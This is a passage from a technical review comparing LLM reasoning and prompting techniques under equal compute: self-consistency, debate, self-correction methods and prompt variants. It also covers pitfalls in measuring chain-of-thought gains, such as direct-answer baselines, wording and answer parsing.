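Wang, Jain and colleagues compared seven strategies in 2024: self-consistency, debate, Reflexion, plan-and-solve, least-to-most, tree of thoughts and progressive hints, which gives the model its earlier answers as hints. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models. Five of their test sets covered mathematics, common sense and questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). Each strategy could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output.

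Self-consistency usually did best when the techniques used the same amount of computing. On HotpotQA it tied with debate and Reflexion, and plan-and-solve did better there when combined with voting. A researcher can combine either plan-and-solve or least-to-most with self-consistency by sampling the prompt many times and counting the answers. On some models and test sets, one of these prompts reached a higher final accuracy than ordinary chain-of-thought. The evidence against them is therefore weaker than the evidence against debate and Reflexion, which sometimes did worse with more computing.

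Tree of thoughts did much better on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With GPT-4, the top answer from tree of thoughts solved 74 of 100 puzzles, while the top answer from 100 chains of thought solved 17. Chain of thought reached only 56 even when a puzzle counted as solved if any of the 100 chains was right. When the researchers replaced the model's ratings of partial solutions with random choices, the top answer from tree of thoughts solved no puzzles. Partial solutions in this game are probably unusually easy to judge, since only a few numbers remain after each step.

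Wang, Jain and colleagues write that tree of thoughts fell well behind self-consistency on the weaker GPT-3.5. Their results table supports this only when any correct attempt counts as a success. Chain-of-thought then leads by 46 to 35. When only the top answer is scored, tree of thoughts leads by 25 to 4.

The study used 100 questions per test set and reported no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates that a paired difference on that many questions has a 95 percent interval of roughly ±3 to ±8 points, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

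### Thirty-six comparisons

Mirzaei repeated the experiment in July 2026 with 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. He or she tested seven techniques on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and four of them also on the 7-billion-parameter model, making 36 comparisons. None of the techniques had access to the correct answers.

The table gives each technique's accuracy minus that of self-consistency, in percentage points, when both use the same amount of computing. An asterisk marks a difference that remains significant after correction for the number of techniques tested on that model and test set.

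| Technique | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy chain | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
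| Reflexion, forced | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best of N | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No technique was reliably better than self-consistency, and in ten comparisons the technique was reliably worse. After a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, only best of N on the 3B model and forced Reflexion on the 7B model, both on MATH-500, remained reliably worse. The experiment could typically detect only differences of about five or six points or more, so it could easily have missed a true advantage of two points.

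All ten significant losses came from techniques that have the model inspect its own work. In five of the six columns, Self-Refine's raw accuracy was exactly that of one greedy chain, for example 66.7 percent for both on MATH-500 with the 7B model. Its three rounds of criticism and rewriting used about five times as many tokens and corrected no more answers than they made wrong. These scores suggest that Self-Refine lost mostly because it used the extra tokens for criticism, when additional samples would have raised accuracy.

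Reflexion's positive results on the smallest model (1.5B) are misleading because the model marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions. The reflection step never ran, so the score is that of a single chain plus a brief verdict. The forced version, which always retries, did worse than self-consistency everywhere.

The finding that no technique won depends partly on how the experiment treated unfinished replies. Mirzaei stopped every reply at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions before they reached an answer, and the scoring program marked these wrong. A vote can still produce the right answer when a few chains are unfinished, but a technique that produces one final solution fails if that solution is cut off. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method answered with the 7B model, best of N was 2.7 points better than self-consistency (p = 0.024), and Self-Refine's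 deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. These questions are easier than the full set, so it is unclear which set gives the right comparison.

### Choosing and counting on the same samples

In a more direct test, Mirzaei took the same eight solutions that the model had chosen from and counted the answers instead. The last two columns below, calculated from Mirzaei's percentages, give the number of questions, out of 150, that only one of the two methods got right.

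| Model and test | Model chooses | Count | Only the choice right | Only the count right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 2 | 4 |

For the two smaller models, counting was significantly better than having the model choose a solution. Both methods used the same solutions, so the loss has to come from the model's choice. The smallest model picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time, so it was hardly comparing them.

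For the 7B model, the two methods were close. Mirzaei argues that this is because the model agreed with the majority more often, not because it had become better at choosing when it disagreed, and predicts that larger models won't overtake the majority count unless they improve at this. The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it at 7B is 11 questions, far too few to show what happens with a model a hundred times larger. The model's choice got three of them right and the count got eight.

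### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had already tested larger models. They asked each model to answer, review its answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched. In the other, the model reviewed its answers without any outside feedback.

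| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, own judgement | Up to two rounds, stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Self-correction seems to work well in the last column but does harm in the one before it. Stopping at the right moment is a large advantage. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so someone who knew which of GPT-3.5's first answers were wrong, and tried two of the other four options at random, would fix half of them and score 87.9 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 89.7 percent after reviewing its answers. Huang and colleagues found that several earlier reports of successful self-correction, including the one for Reflexion, had also used correct answers to decide when to stop.

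Without that help, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K than the reverse. How much accuracy fell depended on the wording of the review prompt. After one round, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5 to 88.0 percent on GSM8K when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0 percent, a difference of one question out of 200, when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. A milder prompt can evidently avoid most of the loss, but none of the prompts tested produced a gain.

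Wang, Jain and colleagues measured GPT-4's weakness at judging its own answers by asking it whether they were right. On GSM8K, it accepted 99 percent of its right answers but rejected only 16 percent of its wrong ones, and on HotpotQA it rejected only 3 percent of the wrong ones. On the harder MATH problems, it rejected 46 percent of the wrong answers but also 9 percent of the right ones. A model that accepts nearly all its answers will correct few of its mistakes, and if it rejects more of them, it may also replace right answers with wrong ones.

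Huang and colleagues also found a weak baseline in the Self-Refine paper. The task was to write text that included every concept on a list, but the instruction to include them all was much clearer in the feedback prompt than in the initial prompt. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 percent. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the initial prompt, the model scored 81.8 percent on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1 percent.

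### Debate and the vote inside it

Debate normally ends with a vote, and voting without discussion would produce part of the same gain. Huang and colleagues compared debate with voting alone on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. They used GPT-3.5 and ran the debates with three agents and Du and colleagues' original prompts.

| Replies per question | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
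| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Debate scored higher than a single reply, which got 76.7 percent, but it was 5.2 points behind self-consistency when both used nine replies. That gap is more than three times the standard error, even without pairing the two methods' results. The second round of debate did not improve the score. Matching the number of replies also favours debate, because it leaves out the computing its agents use to read one another's solutions.

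*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by comparing a vote on five agents' initial answers with a vote taken after several rounds of debate. The table shows averages over seven tests for the version in which every agent reads every other agent's answer.

| Method | Replies per question | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
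| Vote on the first answers | 5 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 15 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 30 | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting scored higher than debate with a third as many replies or fewer. For Qwen, though, its lead over two rounds of debate comes entirely from one set of arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99 percent and debate scored 76, lower than a single agent. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2 and debate 73.4. Llama's results are more convincing because voting still leads by 2.5 points without the arithmetic questions. Debate used three times as many replies in both cases, so even a tie favors voting.

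Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When it receives another agent's answer, it adds one to that answer's weight. Suppose an agent has weight 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it is right 60 percent of the time. If it then receives five answers from agents like itself, on average three are right and two are wrong. Its weights become 9 and 6, so it is still right 60 percent of the time. By chance, a group may drift towards the right answer or the wrong one, but the average across groups stays the same. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

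The proof assumes that agents only count opinions. If correct arguments persuaded them more often than faulty ones, their average accuracy would rise, as proponents of debate hope. Choi and colleagues' measurements are therefore more important evidence than the proof. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, so good arguments apparently had little advantage over bad ones for these models.

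Debate can also weaken the final vote. Agents that have read the same solutions tend to make the same mistakes, so five of their votes carry less information than five independent ones. Wang, Jain and colleagues found that answers became less varied with each round of debate.

Reading other agents' solutions uses tokens that could otherwise go to reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, gave each agent a fixed window of tokens for both the solutions it read and the reasoning it wrote. They tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and compared debate with self-consistency in 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. Self-consistency was significantly better in 57 percent of the combinations and debate in 0.5 percent. The rest showed no significant difference.

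Much of self-consistency's lead over debate depends on how small the window is. With 1,200 tokens, self-consistency led by 42 points, largely because reading the discussion left agents too little room to finish their own solutions. With 6,000 tokens, the lead was under one point. Debate's poor results in small windows are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the discussion. When agents have plenty of room, the objection to debate is that it uses more computation without measurable benefit.

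A few results are more favorable to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which compared open models under the same computing limits, reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, but many of its wins and losses cancelled out. Nguyen and colleagues report that Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found debate ahead when each agent had its own context instead of a shared one.

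In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single chain of reasoning with five multi-agent designs, giving each the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. They tested reasoning models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), on two sets of questions that require several facts to answer. The table shows the average over four models and both test sets, then the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set, MuSiQue.

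| Token limit | All, single | All, debate | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single | Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 41.3 | 44.4 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 47.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 45.8 |

The single chain was slightly better on average, but debate scored 3 to 5 points higher on the strongest model. That comparison may not be fair, because the token limit was only a maximum. A single call to the Gemini models tended to stop well short of it, while several calls together used more tokens. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 45.5 percent at the 5,000-token limit, which closed most of the gap.

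Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument for the single agent. The messages that agents exchange are made from the original context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. The argument holds for an ideal reader, but a real model can have all the information it needs and still fail to work out the answer. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that models use their context imperfectly, and they found that a sequence of agents did better than a single agent when they replaced 70 percent of the context with random tokens.

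None of their designs uses a majority vote, so the experiment doesn't show how self-consistency would have done on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the closest design, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. It was among the weaker designs at low token limits, but at 10,000 tokens it scored 71.9 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easier test set, against 69.2 percent for the single chain. This hints that stronger models may choose among answers better than Mirzaei's small ones did, but confirming it would require comparing the judge's choices with a majority vote on the same answers.

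### Simple and elaborate prompts with many samples

A prompt that does better than another with one sample may do worse with many. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eight strategies on six models and six test sets while increasing the number of samples. One was step-back prompting, which first asks for the principles behind a problem and then for the solution. In one GSM8K problem, the probabilities of the possible answers were as follows.

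| Prompt | Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-back | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Step-back is more accurate with a single sample, by 64 to 60 percent. With a vote among three samples, it leads by only 70.9 to 69.6 percent, and with five, chain-of-thought leads by 76.9 to 75.7 percent. Chain-of-thought gains faster because its wrong answers differ from one another and split the vote. If its wrong answers were all the same, a vote among five samples would be right only 68 percent of the time, as in the earlier example.

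Liu, Li and colleagues found this pattern in about 80 percent of their results, both when they fixed the number of samples and when they fixed the cost, counting each token read as a quarter of a token written. Elaborate prompts often led at first, but "Let's think step by step" overtook them as the number of samples increased. The researchers suspect that detailed instructions steer the model towards particular solutions, which makes its mistakes more alike.

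However, the final lead is small. The researchers used the estimated probabilities to calculate the accuracy that each prompt would approach with unlimited samples, averaged over the test sets.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most | Step-back | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.2 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 83.1 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
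| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.3 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.9 |

Chain-of-thought ranked first for every model, but never by more than a point. The ranking can also reverse on a single test set. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, for example, step-back was best from 20 samples onwards. The main reason to prefer the simple prompt is that the longer ones improve accuracy too little to justify their extra tokens. The two commercial models did nearly as well with just the bare question, probably because they already tended to write out their reasoning.

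Different prompts fail on different questions, so choosing the best one for each question could help much more than drawing more samples. Liu, Li and colleagues confirmed this by using the correct answers to choose the prompt. When Qwen chose the prompts instead, it picked chain-of-thought for 99.7 percent of the questions, and the advantage disappeared.

### Where other techniques can still win

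Most of the results against self-inspection concern models with no special training and no new information. In their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues concluded that self-correction can work when the model has extensive training for the task or reliable outside feedback, such as results from a program that runs its code. Mirzaei cites a 2025 experiment in which a model of about 7 billion parameters beat majority voting after being trained to check its own answers. In Mirzaei's own test, a model of that size without this training only matched majority voting.

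Checking can also supplement a vote. Wang, Jain and colleagues weighted each vote by GPT-4's confidence in the answer. This beat ordinary self-consistency on GSM8K and MATH but did worse on the other three test sets, presumably because GPT-4's confidence was a less reliable sign of correctness there.

Self-consistency in its usual form doesn't work for open-ended writing, because voting requires answers that a program can compare. Madaan and colleagues designed Self-Refine largely for such writing, where a draft can improve in many small ways and there is no majority answer to choose. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, which favours voting. Self-criticism may well improve an essay enough to justify the extra tokens, but testing that would require a different baseline, such as a single draft from a well-written prompt.

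The size of the models is another reason for caution. Mirzaei's largest model has 7 billion parameters and Nguyen and colleagues' has 12 billion, and both are far weaker than the models most people now use. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4, so it isn't confined to small models, but GPT-4 is from 2023. Developers have since trained models to notice and repair mistakes within a single chain of reasoning. With such a model, a separate request to criticise the answer may help less because fewer mistakes remain, or help more because the model is a better judge. Neither Mirzaei's data nor Huang and colleagues' can show which is true.

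Finally, the number of tokens generated is only one measure of computing use. Mirzaei left out input tokens, which favours techniques that feed earlier replies back into the prompt. Best of N uses more input tokens than output tokens, because its last call contains all eight solutions. When Mirzaei counted both, Best of N's deficit on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points for the 3B model, while the difference for the 7B model remained within error. Self-consistency also has an advantage in waiting time, because its chains can all run at once given enough hardware, whereas each round of Self-Refine has to wait for the previous one to finish.

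## Studies of the measurement: direct answers, wording, parsing and sample size

Researchers usually measure the gain from chain-of-thought by comparing it with a direct answer. If the model also works through the problem in its "direct" answer, the two conditions are nearly the same and the measured gain shrinks, however useful the reasoning is. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (November 2026) measured how often this happens and which conclusions it changes.

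One paper collected published claims that a prompting technique helps some models more than others. Twenty of these claims rest on a comparison with a direct answer, and in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. Of these 16 studies, six asked for only the answer, six gave the question or task without limiting the reply, and four showed solved examples without the working. The other four of the 20 seem to have ended the prompt with a cue such as "The answer is" or compared the probabilities of the answer options.

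The count probably overstates the problem. Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought paper is one of the four that showed the model examples that left out the working, and Ariel and colleagues found in their own tests that such examples nearly stop a model from reasoning. Studies that only asked for a bare answer, or didn't restrict the reply at all, are more likely to have the problem.

### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

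Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer the pencil problem with only a number, and it replies "5 × 12 = 60, minus 26 is 34, plus 24 is 58". That reply counts as a direct answer in what Ariel and colleagues call the requested baseline. In the forced baseline, the researcher's program writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens, which is enough for "58" but leaves little room for working.

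The study compared both baselines with chain-of-thought on 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The models ran with greedy decoding and any built-in reasoning switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and 25 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Each model's gain was averaged across 24 prompt templates so that no single phrasing would decide the result. The templates were drawn at random from a larger bank and varied in wording, separators and layout.

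The share of requested answers that run past 16 tokens, *w*, averaged 43 percent on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0 percent for some models to 100 percent for others.

Only some of the long answers contained reasoning. A language model acting as judge checked 2,525 requested answers for any step towards the solution that the question had not already stated. It found one in 63 percent of the long answers on GSM8K, 68 percent on MATH-500 and 44 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1 percent of the short ones. The models therefore reasoned in roughly a quarter of their requested GSM8K answers (0.43 × 0.63 = 0.27), although the prompt told them to show no working.

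Firmer instructions helped only a little. A third of the answers were still long when the prompt added "Do not show any working under any circumstances". Every model answered GSM8K questions at length when the prompt had no instruction about working.

The long answers were also more accurate. On MATH-500, 38.0 percent of them were correct, compared with 17.7 percent of forced answers and 46.9 percent of chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. Short requested answers were about as accurate as forced ones.

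### Which models gain most

Chain-of-thought greatly helped the typical open model against either baseline. On GSM8K, the median gain was 50.0 points over requested answers and 58.9 over forced answers. On MATH-500, the gains were 31.3 and 43.6 points. The choice of baseline matters more when comparing gains across models, because some models reason in their requested answers far more often than others.

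Ariel and colleagues checked which model in each pair gained more. Switching the baseline reversed the order for 20 percent of pairs on GSM8K, 21 percent on MATH-500 and 18 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the template while keeping the baseline reversed it for only 4 to 8 percent.

Some of those reversals involve models with nearly equal gains, where the order hardly matters. The researchers later added six larger models and counted only pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines. Of these, 14 percent still reversed on GSM8K and 15 percent on MATH-500, but only 4 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. The one-in-five figure is also imprecise because it comes from only five model families. When the researchers resampled whole families, the interval for GSM8K ran from 10 to 39 percent.

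The choice of baseline affected some published conclusions but not others. Kojima and colleagues had reported that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues tested this in eight series of models, each containing different sizes from the same developer and generation. On MATH-500, the gain over requested answers rose with size in seven series, but the gain over forced answers did so in only four. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain over requested answers rose with size in six series, and the gain over forced answers did so in all eight.

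Sprague and colleagues' conclusion that chain-of-thought mainly helps with symbolic work held under both baselines. In BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought raised scores on symbolic tasks by 14.5 points more than on language tasks when the baseline was a requested direct answer, and by 18.2 points more when it was a forced one. The models in Sprague and colleagues' study had also mostly given the direct answer at the start of the reply, before any reasoning.

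Few-shot prompting shows the clearest reversal. Placing five questions with bare answers before the real GSM8K question lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for requested answers but raised it by 2.9 points for forced answers. The examples led the models to answer briefly, cutting *w* from 43.7 to 4.0 percent. This lowered accuracy on requested answers because the models lost the benefit of their unrequested reasoning, which was already absent from the forced answers.

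### Correcting for long answers

If we know how often a model answers at length, we can estimate how much its gain will shrink. Let C be its accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its forced accuracy and R its requested accuracy. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chains of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

and subtracting both sides from C gives

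C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

The gain against requested answers should equal the gain against forced answers multiplied by 1 − *w*, where *w* is the share of requested answers that were long. Ariel and colleagues tested this estimate on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 problems, 79 percent of the model's requested answers were long, and the gain against forced answers was 16.0 points. The estimated gain against requested answers was therefore 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 3.9.

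The next table comes from a separate run on 100 questions from each test set. The first three columns of figures give the model's accuracy, again with its reasoning mode off. The cutoff for a long answer on HotpotQA is 64 tokens in this run. Small mismatches between columns are due to rounding.

| Test set | Forced | Requested | Chain-of-thought | *w* | Gain over forced | Gain over requested, estimated | Gain over requested, measured |
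|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.2 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 83.9 | 95.5 | 98.9 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75.9 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.9 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

On MATH-500, the model does much worse when forced to answer immediately. A prompt to reason adds little over the baseline that only requests a direct answer, because the model already reasons in that baseline. Results from that baseline alone could therefore wrongly suggest that written reasoning no longer helps a strong model in mathematics.

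The correction suits Qwen4-Max unusually well because every long mathematics answer that the judge read from this model contained reasoning. It is less accurate for the 29 smaller models. On MATH-500, forced gains ranked 84 of the 406 pairs of these models in a different order from requested gains, and the correction reduced this to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number from 83 to 48, but this result depends on the cutoff for a long answer. With a cutoff of 8 tokens, the corrected gains misordered 115 pairs, more than without the correction, and with 32 tokens they misordered 21.

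The correction did not help on HotpotQA. The researchers had held this dataset back until they finished the other analyses, so it was a fair test of the correction. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so a reply can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning, and the judge found a reasoning step in only 20 percent of the long replies. Chain-of-thought also added 0.7 points for the median model, so tiny differences between the baselines could change the order.

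### Choosing a baseline

The forced baseline has side effects, although it looks like the purer measure. On MATH-500, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 36.2 percent right when asked for a bare answer and 50.7 percent right when the program began its reply. The model wrote almost no long answers when simply asked, so forcing can't have helped by removing reasoning. Starting the reply must have changed how the model answers in some other way.

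The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that will ask its model for a short answer and use whatever comes back should measure the gain against that same request. A researcher who wants to know what written reasoning contributes is better off with the forced baseline, despite its side effects.

Ariel and colleagues estimated how much a team loses by using the wrong baseline. They imagined a team that can use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and gives it to those with the largest gains. If the team will use requested answers but chooses models by their gains over forced answers, the selected models gain 8.8 points less on GSM8K and 13.1 points less on MATH-500 than if it had chosen by gains over requested answers. The opposite mistake reduces the gain by 2 to 3 points. A team that doesn't know which kind of answer it will use can limit the loss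 by testing half its questions with each baseline.

The choice is becoming harder to avoid because, according to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Researchers who want a direct answer from these models have to ask for one in the prompt or write the beginning of the reply themselves. They should report which method they used and how often the model still gave a long answer.

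### Wording

Published comparisons mostly use one wording. Ariel and colleagues' table of earlier claims has 25 entries, including five without a direct-answer baseline. In 17 of the 25, the main results rest on one wording, template or set of examples for each condition. Only two average over several, one over 11 emotional phrases and the other over four persona templates. Four papers don't state the number, and two entries are hard to classify. Some of the 17 did test other wordings outside their main results, as Wei and colleagues did for chain-of-thought.

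Ariel and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Sclar and colleagues and by Mizrahi and colleagues, as evidence that small changes in a prompt's format or wording change accuracy. Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluating models on many prompts instead of one. More recent work suggests that some parts of a prompt matter far more than others.

Ariel and colleagues ranked models by how much they gained from chain-of-thought. They changed one part of the prompt at a time and counted how many pairs of models swapped places in the ranking.

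| What changes | Pairs reversed, GSM8K | Pairs reversed, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested baseline to forced baseline | 20–28% | 21–26% |
| Request for a bare answer, requested baseline | 13% | 9% |
| Request for a bare answer, forced baseline | 1% | 1% |
| Whole template, requested baseline | 6% | 4% |
| "Let's think step by step", requested baseline | 2% | 2% |

The wording of the chain-of-thought instruction hardly mattered, which agrees with Sprague and colleagues' finding that four common versions performed about equally well. The wording of the request for a bare answer mattered much more, because it changed how often the models reasoned. Depending on which of four versions of that request was used, requested answers on GSM8K scored an average of 6.8 to 17.8 points higher than forced ones. A researcher could therefore change the average gain from chain-of-thought by roughly 11 points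 by rewriting one sentence of the baseline prompt.

Rewording the questions can also change scores. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six test sets, including MMLU. They gave the original and paraphrased questions to 34 models. Scores fell significantly on the paraphrases, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

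The models' average scores on the original questions ranged from 24 to 87 percent, so most were too far apart for a few lost points to change their ranking. Six scored almost the same, about 24 percent, probably because they chose the same option every time. Prompting techniques often differ by only a few points, so their ranking could be much less stable than the models' ranking.

Lunardi and colleagues also noticed no change in the answers when they reworded the instructions around the questions, although they did not test this systematically. Their method took the model's single most probable next token as its answer, so the model had no chance to reason. This may explain why their observation seems to contradict the evidence on sensitivity to wording. The forced baseline was much the same in this respect, and there Ariel and colleagues also found that rewording the request made little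 difference. The wording of a request for a bare answer probably matters most when the model is free to decide how much to write.

Large effects on single questions can also cancel out in an average. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between these two prompts on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Averaged over all the questions, the difference nearly disappeared.

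With 100 attempts per prompt, gaps that large can't be luck. But nobody could have predicted which questions would do better with a polite prompt and which with a rude one, so the finding gives users no reason to prefer either. It also shows why someone who tries two prompts on a single question and sees one fail learns very little about which prompt is better.

### Finding the answer in the reply

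Preet and colleagues' ReasonLab experiment shows how much an answer-extraction error can distort measured accuracy. Their Self-Analogical prompt has the model answer three practice questions before the real one, with all four answers in the same format. If the program scores the first answer instead of the last, the technique's measured accuracy falls from 52.96 to 22.50 percent. For the other prompts, the same change moves accuracy by 0.10 points on average.

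This mistake probably affected the first version of their paper, which reported an accuracy of 21.38 percent for Self-Analogical. Preet and colleagues had considered a parsing problem but ruled it out as the main cause of the low score, because the score stayed low even among replies in which the program found an answer. That check could not detect the mistake, because those replies included ones where the program had picked up the answer to a practice question.

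Mirzaei cites the first version of that paper, which the reference list gives as *Simplicity Paradox*, as evidence that plain prompts match or beat elaborate ones in most cases. The citation was accurate when Mirzaei made it, because the first version concluded that no elaborate technique reliably beat a plain prompt. The later version reports gains of about 4 to 5 points from prompts that ask for reasoning.

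The parsing error explains only part of the change between versions. It accounts for Self-Analogical's move from last place to first, but parsing a different answer barely affects the scores for chain-of-thought or plan-and-solve. Preet and colleagues also regrouped their models. The first version's ten "non-reasoning" configurations included two from the GPT-OSS family that had reasoning switched on. If those two gained nothing and the other eight gained 4.4 points, the average would still be about 3.5, so something else must also have changed. The two versions don't make clear what it was.

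Mirzaei reports a similar error in the equal-cost experiment. The scoring program took a majority vote whenever a record contained several solutions. That was correct for debate but wrong for best of N, in which the model chooses one solution. The error made best of N look slightly better than self-consistency at equal cost, when it was worse. Mirzaei noticed the error only because the score for best of N matched the score for a majority vote to the decimal place.

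Missing replies can distort a comparison too. In Mirzaei's first runs, 151 best-of-N requests failed because eight long solutions did not fit into one prompt. Hard problems tend to have long solutions, so the remaining questions were easier. A single chain of thought from the smallest model scored 67.9 percent on the 78 remaining MATH-500 questions and 47.3 percent on all 150. Mirzaei reran the failed requests. Dropping them would have meant comparing best of N on easier questions with other techniques on the full set.

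A strict format rule can inflate the measured gain from a prompting technique. Ariel and colleagues told the models to put the final answer in a box and scored every reply twice. Strict scoring required the box, while content scoring also accepted a correct answer outside it. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually omitted the box when it answered directly, so its gain from chain-of-thought was 85.4 points with strict scoring and 56.8 with content scoring.

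Solved examples had the same effect. On BIG-Bench Hard, five examples with bare answers raised requested accuracy by 21.7 points under strict scoring but by only 1.4 under content scoring. The examples mostly taught the models to use the box, and the share of replies in the right format rose from 56 to 99 percent. Better formatting is useful to someone whose software needs the box, but it is little evidence of whether examples help a model solve problems.

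The limit on reply length can have an even larger effect. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models on MATH-500 with built-in reasoning switched on. With a cap of 30,720 tokens, the models averaged 85.5 percent. When the researchers counted replies longer than 3,072 tokens as wrong, the average fell to 51.7 percent, slightly below the 53.3 percent the same models scored when asked for only the answer. A researcher using only the lower cap might have concluded that built-in reasoning does not help with competition mathematics.

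### How many questions

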